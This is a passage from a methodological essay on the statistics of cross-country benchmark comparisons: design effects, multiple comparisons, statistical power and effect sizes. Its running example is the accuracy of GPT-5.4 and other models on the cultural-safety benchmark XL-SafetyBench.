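Measured values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for maths problems that share a template and differ in details such as the numbers. One of his tests used 20 templates with five problems from each, the same structure as a country's set in XL-SafetyBench. Scores on such samples had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, compared with 2.7 points when each of the 100 problems came from a different template. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time when they ignored the grouping. For software tasks from the same code repository, Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.03 to 0.04. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about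 industrial maintenance, reports values of 0.87 to 0.91 for variants of one rule. Allowing for these values widened its interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

XL-SafetyBench probably falls between these extremes. GPT-5.4 recognised 85% of the sensitivities in the short requests but only 64% in the longer scenarios, so some of its failures in the scenarios must involve sensitivities that it can recognise. It may miss one of these in one scenario and spot it in the next. If it always misses the 15% that it failed to recognise in the short requests and is equally likely to spot each of the others, ρ is about 0.3. The true value would be higher if some of the sensitivities it can recognise were easier to spot than others.

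If the individual scores are available, the simplest method is to average the five scores for each sensitivity and treat the 20 averages as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √20. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 groups and underestimate the standard error with fewer. Qiu's results suggest that the underestimate is modest with 20 groups. When he resampled whole templates from sets of 20, his intervals contained the true score 93% of the time, compared with 85% for sets of ten.

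The number of scenarios behind a score can also vary. Choi and colleagues count only relevant responses, so a model is neither credited nor penalised when it misunderstands a scenario and replies about something else. GPT-5.4 gave only relevant responses, so its denominator is 100 in every country. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70.7% for Germany is 70 out of 99. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave relevant responses to only 25 of the French scenarios, which would double the standard error at any given score compared with 100 scenarios. If a model's responses to the hardest scenarios are excluded in one country and none are excluded in another, comparing its scores for the two countries is also no longer fair. Choi and colleagues recalculated the scores over all responses and found almost the same ranking of models.

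### Asking the same question again

A model may answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from the model's varying answers. With n items and K answers to each:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance of answers/K)/n

More runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, where items range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Running the Korean scenarios 50 times would give a precise score for those scenarios, but the scenarios would still cover only 20 sensitivities.

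Researchers should average the runs for each item before they calculate the standard error. Counting every run as a separate item treats repeated answers as independent evidence. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals models mention, collected 2,400 answers by giving the models each prompt 20 times. Because answers to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.26), these were worth about 407 independent answers.

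Choi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This reduces variation between runs. Answers can still vary because of how a provider processes requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of public AI bodies whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and South Korea. The guidance recommends several runs per item and a standard error or interval with every result. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour that the researcher is measuring. It can even make scores noisier, since an item the model used to get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and an item at 40% may become one it always gets wrong.

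### Forty-five comparisons among ten countries

Ten countries form 45 pairs. If a model were equally good for all ten and a researcher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, two or three pairs would appear to differ on average. The chance of at least one false finding would be about 63%. It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each country appears in nine of the pairs, so false findings tend to occur together. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found that at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations.

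The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, a gap has to exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. Applying both thresholds to GPT-5.4's ten scores shows how much the list of "significant" country gaps depends on which threshold is used.

| Threshold | Significant pairs if scenarios are independent | Significant pairs if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each pair | 14 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
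| Bonferroni | 7 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

If the scenarios are treated as independent, seven pairs still differ significantly after the correction. Six of them compare the United States with another country, and the seventh compares South Korea with Türkiye. With a ρ of 0.5, even the 33-point gap between the United States and Türkiye falls just short of the corrected threshold, at 3.1 standard errors. The gaps may still be real, but 20 sensitivities per country may be too few to establish which pairs differ.

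Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test of whether any scores differ. For separate country sets, this can be a chi-squared test. The statistic for GPT-5.4 is 37.2, far above the 5% threshold of 16.9, but dividing it by a design effect of 3 reduces it to 12.4, which is below the threshold. The conclusion that GPT-5.4 performs differently on any of these countries therefore depends on a correlation that can't be calculated from the country totals.

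A researcher who compares only the United States and South Korea would need to correct for the other 44 pairs if they picked that pair from the finished table, but not if they chose it before seeing any results.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a true gap of a given size. For two independent sets, a 5% level and 80% power, each set needs about:

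n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Cohen's d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the item scores. Detecting a d of 0.2 takes about 390 items per set. At accuracies around 80%, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a d of 0.2 is a gap of eight percentage points. Sets of 100 items can reliably detect only a d of about 0.4 or larger, which is a gap of at least 16 points at the same accuracy.

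By this standard, XL-SafetyBench is too small to reliably detect a ten-point gap. If GPT-5.4's true scores were 85% and 75%, a comparison of two sets of 100 independent scenarios would detect the difference only 43% of the time. With five scenarios per sensitivity and a ρ of 0.5, this would fall to 18%. Reaching 80% power would take about 250 scenarios per country if they were independent, or about 740, from nearly 150 sensitivities, if they were correlated in this way. Choi and colleagues consider 100 scenarios enough for comparing countries, which is reasonable for the largest gaps but not for a ten-point gap.

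Going from five to ten scenarios for each of the 20 sensitivities would double the work and, with a ρ of 0.5, narrow the interval by only about 4%. Using the same effort to write five scenarios for each of 20 new sensitivities would narrow it by 29%.

Parallel sets usually need fewer items because shared difficulty cancels out, but grouping can still matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, an exam set whose 14 subjects average about 859 questions each. The median ρ for the differences between two models was only 0.001, but because the groups were so large, the median design effect was 1.88. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair of models whose difference was concentrated in certain subjects. A large parallel set could similarly make the gap between two languages seem more precisely measured than it is if the model's weakness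 in one language is mostly confined to a few subjects.

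## Turning a gap into an effect size

A ten-point gap in accuracy and a half-point gap on a five-point rating scale have no common unit, so it is hard to say which is larger. Cohen's d removes the unit by dividing the difference between two averages by a standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual version for two independent groups, which divides by the pooled standard deviation:

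d = (mean_A − mean_B)/s_pooled

s_pooled = √(((n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²)/(n_A + n_B − 2))

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations in the two groups, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of observations. When the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of s_A² and s_B². A d of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart.

### Effect sizes for right-or-wrong items

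For items scored right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so a reader can calculate d from the two accuracies alone. If a model scores 80% on country A's items and 65% on country B's, the squared standard deviations are 0.160 and 0.228. Their average is 0.194, and the square root of that is 0.44, so d is 0.15/0.44 = 0.34.

The standard deviation is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.5. A ten-point gap near the middle of the scale therefore gives a d of about 0.10/0.5 = 0.2, whatever the items are about. The standard deviation shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so the same ten-point gap gives a larger d there.

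Cohen's h is an alternative designed for proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p_A − 2 arcsin √p_B

The arcsine, measured in radians, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the standard error of h depends only on the number of items, not on the accuracies. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether models can control their own internal states, uses d for continuous measurements and h for the share of answers of a given kind.

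The odds ratio divides the odds of a correct answer for one country by the odds for the other:

odds ratio = [p_A/(1 − p_A)]/[p_B/(1 − p_B)]

The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is the difference in logits. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating models, reports the odds ratio for right-or-wrong outcomes, alongside d and significance tests. The table compares the measures for four gaps of ten points.

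| Accuracies | d | h | Odds ratio | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| 85% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.89 | 0.64 |
| 95% and 85% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.35 | 1.21 |
| 98% and 88% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 6.68 | 1.90 |

The values of d and h are almost the same throughout, but the odds ratio rises much faster near the top of the scale. A model that scores 98% for one country and 88% for another makes six times as many errors for the second. The odds ratio reflects this better than d, which matters for sets on which the best models score above 90%.

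### One gap, three values of d

These calculations treat each answer as one observation. Many papers instead compare average scores across several models, so the standard deviation measures variation among models rather than among answers. Choi and colleagues' results for ten leading models on XL-SafetyBench show how much this matters. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model noticed the cultural sensitivity.

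| Model | United States | South Korea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 89.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 88.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
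| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.0 | 73.0 | 11.0 |
| Average | 69.5 | 59.8 | 9.7 |

Suppose first that the unit is a single answer. Ten models answering 100 scenarios give about 1,000 answers per country. The variances are 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212 for the United States and 0.598 × 0.402 = 0.240 for South Korea. Their average is 0.226, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.476 and d is 0.097/0.476 = 0.20.

If the unit is a model's score, each country has only ten observations. The standard deviation is 23.9 points for the American scores and 30.7 for the Korean scores. The pooled standard deviation is 27.5 points, so d = 9.7/27.5 = 0.35.

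A researcher could also divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of the ten differences in the last column, since the same models were tested on both sets. That standard deviation is only 11.0 points, so d is 9.7/11.0 = 0.88. Lakens calls this paired version d_z.

By the usual conventions, one gap of 9.7 points is therefore small, fairly small or large, depending on the unit. The paired value is so high because models that do well on the American scenarios also tend to do well on the Korean ones. With r as the correlation between the two sets of scores, the standard deviation of the differences is:

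s_diff = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)

Here r is 0.95, so most of the variation between models cancels out. Lakens illustrates this with invented ratings of two films. The same ratings give a d of 1.13 if different people rated each film, and a d_z of 1.50 if the same ten people rated both.

The three values compare the country gap with different kinds of variation. The d of 0.20 compares it with all the variation between individual answers, including variation due to the model and the scenario. The d of 0.35 compares it with the differences between models. Scores on the American scenarios range from 25% to 90%, so switching between two of these ten models would usually change the score more than switching countries. The paired d of 0.88 measures how consistent the gap is from model to model. Eight of the ten models did better on the American scenarios, but the gap ranges from −9 to 26 points.

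### Why more averaging gives a larger d

Psychologists have met this problem in experiments where many people respond to many words. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed a study in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. People responded about 16 milliseconds faster when a similar string had flashed up just before. Relative to the variation in single responses, the effect had a d of 0.087. The paired d was 0.87 after averaging each person's responses, and 1.24 after averaging the responses to each word.

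The paired d also depended on how many responses went into each person's average. It was 0.19 with 20 words and 0.87 with 420, although the typical speed-up was the same. Averaging over more words reduces the random variation in each person's score, so the speed-up varies less from person to person and d increases.

The same would happen with language models. If Choi and colleagues had written 1,000 scenarios per country, each model's score would be less noisy, and the paired d would probably be larger even if the gap stayed at 9.7 points. Two benchmarks of different lengths can therefore give different paired d values for country gaps of the same size.

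*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) shows how the effect size depends on the unit of analysis. It tested ten models, each developed in a particular country, in six languages. The models averaged 77.3% in their home country's language and 65.0% in the other languages. A t-test comparing the ten home-language accuracies with the 50 other-language accuracies gave t = 1.72, which was not statistically significant. Lakens's conversion, d = t√(1/n_A + 1/n_B), turns this into a d of about 0.6. With individual answers as the unit, the same 12-point gap would give a d of a little under 0.3. The paper warns that scores from the same model are related and that the questions were not equally hard in every language.

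### What the paired value leaves out

All ten models answered the same 100 American and 100 Korean scenarios. If another draw of scenarios had made the American set five points harder for every model, the average difference would have fallen from 9.7 to 4.7 points. The standard deviation of the differences would have stayed at 11.0, so the paired d would have dropped from 0.88 to 0.43. Such a shift can't be detected from the ten differences, because it changes them all equally. A shift of five points is quite possible, since the standard error of GPT-5.4's gap is 5.6 points even if all the scenarios are independent.

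The table's approximate 95% intervals for the three values of d do not properly allow for such a shift either, because they treat the units in each row as independent.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard deviation | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | About 1,000 per country | 47.6 points | 0.20 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| One model's score | 10 per country | 27.5 points | 0.35 | −0.5 to 1.2 |
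| One model's difference | 10 | 11.0 points | 0.88 | 0.1 to 1.6 |

The interval for single answers is narrow only because it counts ten models' answers to one scenario as ten independent pieces of evidence. The other intervals treat the models as a random sample, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each made two of the ten, and models from the same company may share strengths and weaknesses.

A mixed-effects model can account for chance variation from both models and items because it estimates the two separately. Brysbaert and Stevens add up all the variances from such a model and divide the average difference by the square root of the total. In their data, this gives an effect size of 0.087, the same as for single responses. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) provides worked examples. Applying the method to XL-SafetyBench would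 require the individual results for each scenario.

### An interval for one model's d

A researcher interested in GPT-5.4 alone can avoid the question of how to sample models. Its scores of 85% for the United States and 75% for South Korea give a pooled standard deviation of √((0.1275 + 0.1875)/2) = 0.397 and a d of 0.10/0.397 = 0.25. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gives a standard formula for its standard error:

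standard error of d = √((n_A + n_B)/(n_A·n_B) + d²/(2(n_A + n_B)))

With 100 scenarios per country, the standard error is √(0.0200 + 0.0002) = 0.142. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.53, so the true effect could slightly favour South Korea or be more than twice the estimate.

The other measures lead to the same conclusion. Cohen's h is 0.25, with a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.141 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.53. The odds ratio is 1.89, with an interval from about 0.9 to 3.9, where 1 means no difference.

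None of the three intervals accounts for correlation between scenarios about the same sensitivity. If that correlation is 0.5, the interval for d widens to about −0.23 to 0.73. The estimate stays at 0.25, so readers of a paper that reported only d could not see the extra uncertainty.

### An audit of individualism in advice

Effect sizes are also common in studies where no answer is right or wrong. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether models give more individualist advice than people in the user's country would favour. It put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

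For nine countries, each model received every dilemma in three forms: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, each model received every dilemma once, in English and without a country name. The models gave 840 answers in total.

Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted the country's average on a related question in the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale. Overall, the answers were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, meaning the answers were less individualist than the survey average.

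These numbers measure the values a model expresses. A gap of zero would mean its advice matched the survey average, which could still be poor advice for the person asking.

A large gap can also arise without the model treating a country differently. Nigeria's local-language prompts were in English and named no country, so they had the same wording as the American ones. The answers averaged 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, but subtracting the survey values leaves a gap of about 2.1 points for Nigeria and 0.65 for the United States.

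The study's d values for differences between models have fairly narrow intervals. The d between Claude and Gemini is 0.319, with a bootstrap interval from 0.15 to 0.49. (A bootstrap recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data.) The d between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is 0.330, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.50. The d between Claude and GPT-5.4 is only 0.017.

The effect size also depends on the choice of standard deviation. Claude's average gap is 0.43 points larger than Gemini's, and a d of 0.319 implies a standard deviation of about 1.3. Much of that spread comes from the survey values, which run from 1 to 5 across countries and questions. These values are the same for every model, so they cancel out of the difference between Claude and Gemini but still enlarge the standard deviation. One judge's ratings of the answers had a standard deviation of only 0.73. If the averaged ratings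 varied by a similar amount, dividing by that figure would give a d of about 0.6.

The effects of language and country name are much less certain. Jeripity Venkata compared the answers for the nine countries with the plain English answers for the United States. Negative values mean the advice became more collectivist.

| Model | d for local language | 95% interval | d for country name | 95% interval |
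|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.42 to −0.18 | −1.21 | −1.86 to −0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −1.13 to 0.27 | −0.55 | −1.35 to 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −1.00 to 0.28 | −0.61 | −1.28 to −0.06 |

The intervals are wide because the American baseline has only ten answers per model, against 90 in each of the other conditions. Jeripity Venkata describes the effect of naming a country as large for all three models, but Claude's interval includes zero and GPT-5.4's nearly does. A more direct test of the effect of language compared local-language and English prompts that named the same country. The average differences were only 0.09 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale, and their direction varied by model.

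Even these intervals may be too narrow, because answers to the same dilemma tend to resemble one another. The test statistic for Claude's average gap was 10.8 when the analysis treated all answers as independent, but between 3.9 and 6.8 in statistical models that allowed for similarities within dilemmas or countries. The simpler test therefore overstates the evidence, although the paper calls it conservative. Claude's individualist lean is still clear at the lower values.

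### Repeated answers that barely vary

A model's repeated answers to a question often vary less than different people's answers would, which can make d very large. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times to rate, from 1 to 6, how much a person in country A should defer to their parents. It answers 4 in 90 runs and 5 in the other 10, averaging 4.1. For country B, it answers 5 in 90 runs and 4 in the other 10, averaging 4.9. Both standard deviations are 0.3, so d is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If people in the two countries gave the same averages with a standard deviation of 1.2, d would be about 0.67.

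Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, observed such inflation when they gave four models the questions from 14 psychology experiments. They collected 1,000 responses for each set-up and varied the temperature. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effect sizes were above 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. None of the human studies had an effect above 2.0. In some cases the models' responses varied too little to calculate an effect size.

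Raising the temperature may not make models' answers as varied as people's. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to rate how strongly people from the United States, Mexico and Chile would express various emotions, running each prompt 190 times. For the United States, the models used the equivalent of 2.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 4.9 for human participants. Most models' answers did not become significantly more varied at higher temperatures.

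Bhattacharyya and colleagues dropped the human study's analysis of variance because it broke down when the responses hardly varied. They instead measured differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is expressed in scale points and isn't divided by a standard deviation, so low variation doesn't inflate it.

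Accuracy gaps have the same problem if researchers use whole runs as the unit. Suppose they ran GPT-5.4 on both XL-SafetyBench sets 20 times, and it again averaged 85% and 75%, with a standard deviation of two points between runs on each set. Then d would be 10/2 = 5 with runs as the unit, but still about 0.25 with scenarios as the unit. The larger figure shows that the gap is big compared with the noise in GPT-5.4's answers, but it gives no information about other scenarios.

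*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers as if they came from different people also makes intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around independent units, such as distinct prompts.

### What to report with d

Lakens notes that several calculations share the name Cohen's d. A paper therefore needs to state the unit of observation, the number of units for each country and the standard deviation used in the formula. It should also report the original averages, so readers can see the gap in points and calculate another version of d. For comparisons across studies, Lakens generally recommends dividing by the average standard deviation of the two groups, even when the data are paired. For the ten XL-SafetyBench models, this gives 0.36, close to the unpaired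 value.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), which compares models' personality scores in four languages, provides most of this information. It gives the formula, states that each comparison uses 400 female and 400 male runs, and includes bootstrap intervals in its supplementary data. These details show that its d values measure gender differences relative to variation between runs.

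Researchers should also state what they treated as independent when calculating an interval. If they used a bootstrap, they should say whether they resampled single answers, whole groups of related items or models. An adequate report for GPT-5.4 could read: "85 of 100 American and 75 of 100 Korean scenarios; d = 0.25, using the pooled standard deviation across scenarios; 95% interval −0.23 to 0.73, assuming a correlation of 0.5 among the five scenarios for each sensitivity."

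## What a small or moderate effect means in practice

GPT-5.4 performs better on American scenarios than on Korean ones, with a d of 0.25. Many researchers would call this a small effect, following a convention that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced for planning studies. Researchers have to assume an effect size to work out how many participants to recruit, and Cohen offered defaults of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large.

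### Where the labels come from

In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) explains that he intended a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer. A small effect was noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect was as far above medium as small was below it. In his data, the average heights of 15- and 16-year-old girls differed by about 0.2 standard deviations, and those of 13- and 18-year-old girls by about 0.8.

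Cohen acknowledged that he had set the values subjectively, and he recommended them only when a researcher had no better basis for choosing. According to Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, he later told friends that he regretted suggesting them.

The labels are also inconsistent across measures. Cohen called a correlation of 0.3 medium and one of 0.5 large, but a d of 0.8, which he called a large difference between two groups, is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.37.

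Funder and Ozer object that "small" has no meaning unless we say what the effect is small compared with, or for what purpose. They suggest comparing an effect with well-understood findings or working out its consequences. They also propose their own labels for effects measured as correlations. The table converts these correlations to d for two groups of equal size. Its last column is explained below.

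| d | Cohen's label | Funder and Ozer's label | Chance that a random draw from the higher group wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | | Very small | 53% |
| 0.20 | Small | Small | 56% |
| 0.41 | | Medium | 61% |
| 0.50 | Medium | | 64% |
| 0.63 | | Large | 67% |
| 0.80 | Large | | 71% |
| 0.87 | | Very large | 73% |

Funder and Ozer set lower values than Cohen for medium and large effects, partly because psychologists seldom find effects as big as Cohen's values. They cite a survey of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology, which averaged 0.19. They warn that a "very large" effect in psychology is probably an overestimate.

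New labels don't fully solve the problem. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found that neither of Cohen's suggestions works, whether comparing an effect with past findings or using fixed benchmarks. Published effects are inflated, which distorts comparisons with past findings, and typical effects differ too much between branches of psychology for one set of benchmarks to fit them all.

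Psychologists usually calculate d by dividing a difference by the variation among people. A d for one model's accuracy instead uses the variation among right and wrong answers, so there is no reason to expect 0.2 to mean the same in both cases.

### Overlap between two groups

One way to avoid labels is to ask how often a random member of the higher-scoring group beats a random member of the other. If both groups have normal, bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the chance is:

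chance of winning = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The chance is 50% when d is 0, 56% when d is 0.2 and 64% when d is 0.5. So even with a medium effect, a randomly chosen score from the lower group is higher than one from the other group more than a third of the time.

Matsumoto, Grissom and Dinnel (2001), in *Do Between-Culture Differences Really Mean That People Are Different?*, recommended this measure for comparisons between nations. They reanalysed a study in which 124 Americans and 110 Japanese rated the intensity of emotion in posed facial expressions on a nine-point scale. For disgust, the Americans averaged 5.81 and the Japanese 5.43. The original analysis found this difference highly significant (p < 0.001), but the standardised difference was only 0.23, and a random American gave a higher rating than a random Japanese person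 just 56% of the time. For anger, that percentage was about 84%.

Matsumoto and colleagues worried that researchers who relied on statistical significance alone would turn slight average differences into stereotypes about individuals. They declined to set a threshold for a meaningful difference and wanted authors to report the effect size so that readers could apply their own standard.

A squared correlation, often described as the share of variance explained, can make a difference look smaller than it is. Funder and Ozer advise against using it for this reason, as do Matsumoto and colleagues. The reanalysis seems to have used the squared value by mistake. It reports a correlation of 0.01 between nationality and disgust ratings and calls it negligible, but a standardised difference of 0.23 implies a correlation of 0.11, which is about 0.01 when squared.

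The normal curve is a poor fit for items scored right or wrong, but the same comparison is easy to make directly from the success rates. GPT-5.4 succeeds on 85% of the American scenarios and 75% of the Korean ones. If one scenario is drawn at random from each set, the model succeeds only on the American one 21% of the time (0.85 × 0.25) and only on the Korean one 11% of the time (0.75 × 0.15). In the remaining 68% of draws, it succeeds on both or fails on both.

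### When a small d hides a large difference in errors

If a model scores 97% for country A and 93% for country B, d is about 0.18, which is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. But the model makes 30 errors per 1,000 questions for A and 70 for B, more than twice as many. The table shows five pairs of scores with almost the same d.

| Accuracies | d | Errors per 1,000 | Extra errors per 1,000 | Error ratio |
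|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.20 | 500 and 600 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 87% and 80% | 0.19 | 130 and 200 | 70 | 1.5 |
| 95% and 90% | 0.19 | 50 and 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 97% and 93% | 0.18 | 30 and 70 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 99% and 96% | 0.19 | 10 and 40 | 30 | 4.0 |

As accuracy rises, the number of extra errors falls while the ratio grows. Which of the two matters depends on the decision. An agency that pays to correct each mistake will care about the extra errors. The ratio is more useful for judging whether people in B bear an unfair share of the mistakes, or how far the model would have to improve to treat them equally.

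The ratio of error rates is hard to estimate when errors are rare. With 100 items per country, accuracies of 97% and 93% mean three errors and seven, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Faulty answer keys also distort the ratio more when accuracy is near 100%. If two correct answers in each set were marked wrong because of faulty keys, the model's real error rates would be 1% and 5%, and the true ratio would be 5 instead of about 2.3.

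A small difference can become important with repeated use. Funder and Ozer use an example from baseball, where a batter's average is the share of turns at bat that produce a hit. Averages of 0.300 and 0.200 differ by ten percentage points, a d of only 0.23. Over a season of about 550 turns, the first player gets 165 hits and the second gets 110, and their salaries differ by millions of dollars.

If errors are independent, someone who asks a model 20 questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer when the model's accuracy is 97%, and a 77% chance when it is 93%.

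Primbs and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, warn that this argument could justify calling any small effect important. They ask for evidence that an effect has consequences, or at least for reasoning that someone could prove wrong. Funder and Ozer also accept that some effects level off or reverse with repetition. For a language model, the evidence would include how often people in country B ask such questions, whether they notice the wrong answers and how much those answers harm them.

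### Dilution by items that do not depend on culture

A small average gap can also hide a large gap on a few items. If s is the share of culture-specific items in both sets, then:

average gap = s × gap on culture-specific items + (1 − s) × gap on the other items

Suppose a model scores 80% on culture-agnostic items for both country A and country B. On culture-specific items, it scores 80% for A and 50% for B, a gap of 30 points (d = 0.66). If culture-specific items make up 28% of each country's set, the gap across the whole set is 8.4 points (d = 0.20). If they make up 10%, the gap is 3 points (d = 0.07).

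To detect this, researchers have to know which items depend on culture. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) labelled a sample of the English exam questions they had translated, taking 50 from each of 57 subjects, or 2,850 in all. At least three annotators marked whether answering each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A question counted as "culturally sensitive" if half or more of them applied the same tag.

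By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and maths. The sample gave every subject equal weight, so the overall share in the full set of about 14,000 questions may differ.

Of the sensitive questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were tagged as Western, and most of those concerned the United States. A low score on the Hindi translations of the sensitive questions is therefore very little evidence about a model's knowledge of India.

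Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language, on the whole sample and on each part of it. On the culture-agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by a total of 3.7 positions. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 positions.

Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the two question sets. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. There are fewer than half as many sensitive questions, so rankings based on them are noisier. Ranking the models on random sets of 792 questions would show how much the rankings change because of set size alone.

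The two groups of questions also differ in subject. The largest open models averaged 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones, which include nearly all the science and medicine. Singh and colleagues also built a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language. On that version, models did worse on the sensitive questions, and their scores varied more across languages.

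These rankings are now out of date, since the 14 models are from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2026, Choi and colleagues gave ten newer models 500 Global MMLU questions, half of them culturally sensitive, in ten languages. Average accuracy ranged from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English. That gap has a d of 0.14, although errors were 44% more common in Korean than in English. If the whole gap came from the culturally sensitive questions, the gap on those questions would be 9.6 points.

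### Yardsticks for a gap

A gap is easier to judge when compared with other differences measured on the same items, such as the improvement from one model version to the next. If a new version gains eight points on country B's set, and B is eight points behind country A, then users in B get roughly the performance that users in A had one version earlier, provided the two sets are equally hard.

XL-SafetyBench allows a rough comparison of the gaps between countries with the gap between two models, though the models aren't a clean pair of successive versions. Averaged over ten countries, GPT-5.4 detected the cultural sensitivity in 64.4% of scenarios, about 22 points more than the 42.8% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model released seven months earlier. GPT-5.4's gap between the United States and South Korea is ten points, about half as large. Its gap between the United States and India is 22 points,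 and its 63% for India is below GPT-5 mini's 70% for the United States. If the Indian and American scenarios are equally hard, Indian users of GPT-5.4 get less help with such sensitivities than American users of GPT-5 mini.

A gap can also be compared with the effect of prompt wording. A researcher can write several versions of the instructions that mean the same thing and run both countries' sets with each. The variation in the gap matters more than the variation in the scores. Suppose three wordings give scores of 85%, 80% and 77% for A, and 75%, 71% and 66% for B. The scores move by up to nine points, but the difference between A and B stays between nine and 11 points, so the choice of wording can't explain the gap.

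Changing the language of the prompt is a bigger intervention. Choi and colleagues compared prompts in English and in the local language for seven countries. The overall average was almost the same, but switching to English changed individual countries' scores by between −6.3 and +4.2 points. The choice of language could therefore change the gap between two of these countries by as much as 10.5 points.

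Task format had the largest effect. Choi and colleagues found that the ten leading models recognised the problem in 83.2% of XL-SafetyBench's short, direct requests but in only 49.9% of the longer scenarios that embed the same 200 sensitivities. This 33-point drop corresponds to a d of about 0.75 and triples the error rate. It is slightly larger than the 32-point difference between the models' average scores for the United States and India, the highest- and lowest-scoring countries.

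| Change | Difference in recognition |
|---|---|
| From the United States to South Korea, GPT-5.4 | 10.0 points |
| From the local language to English, by country | −6.3 to +4.2 points |
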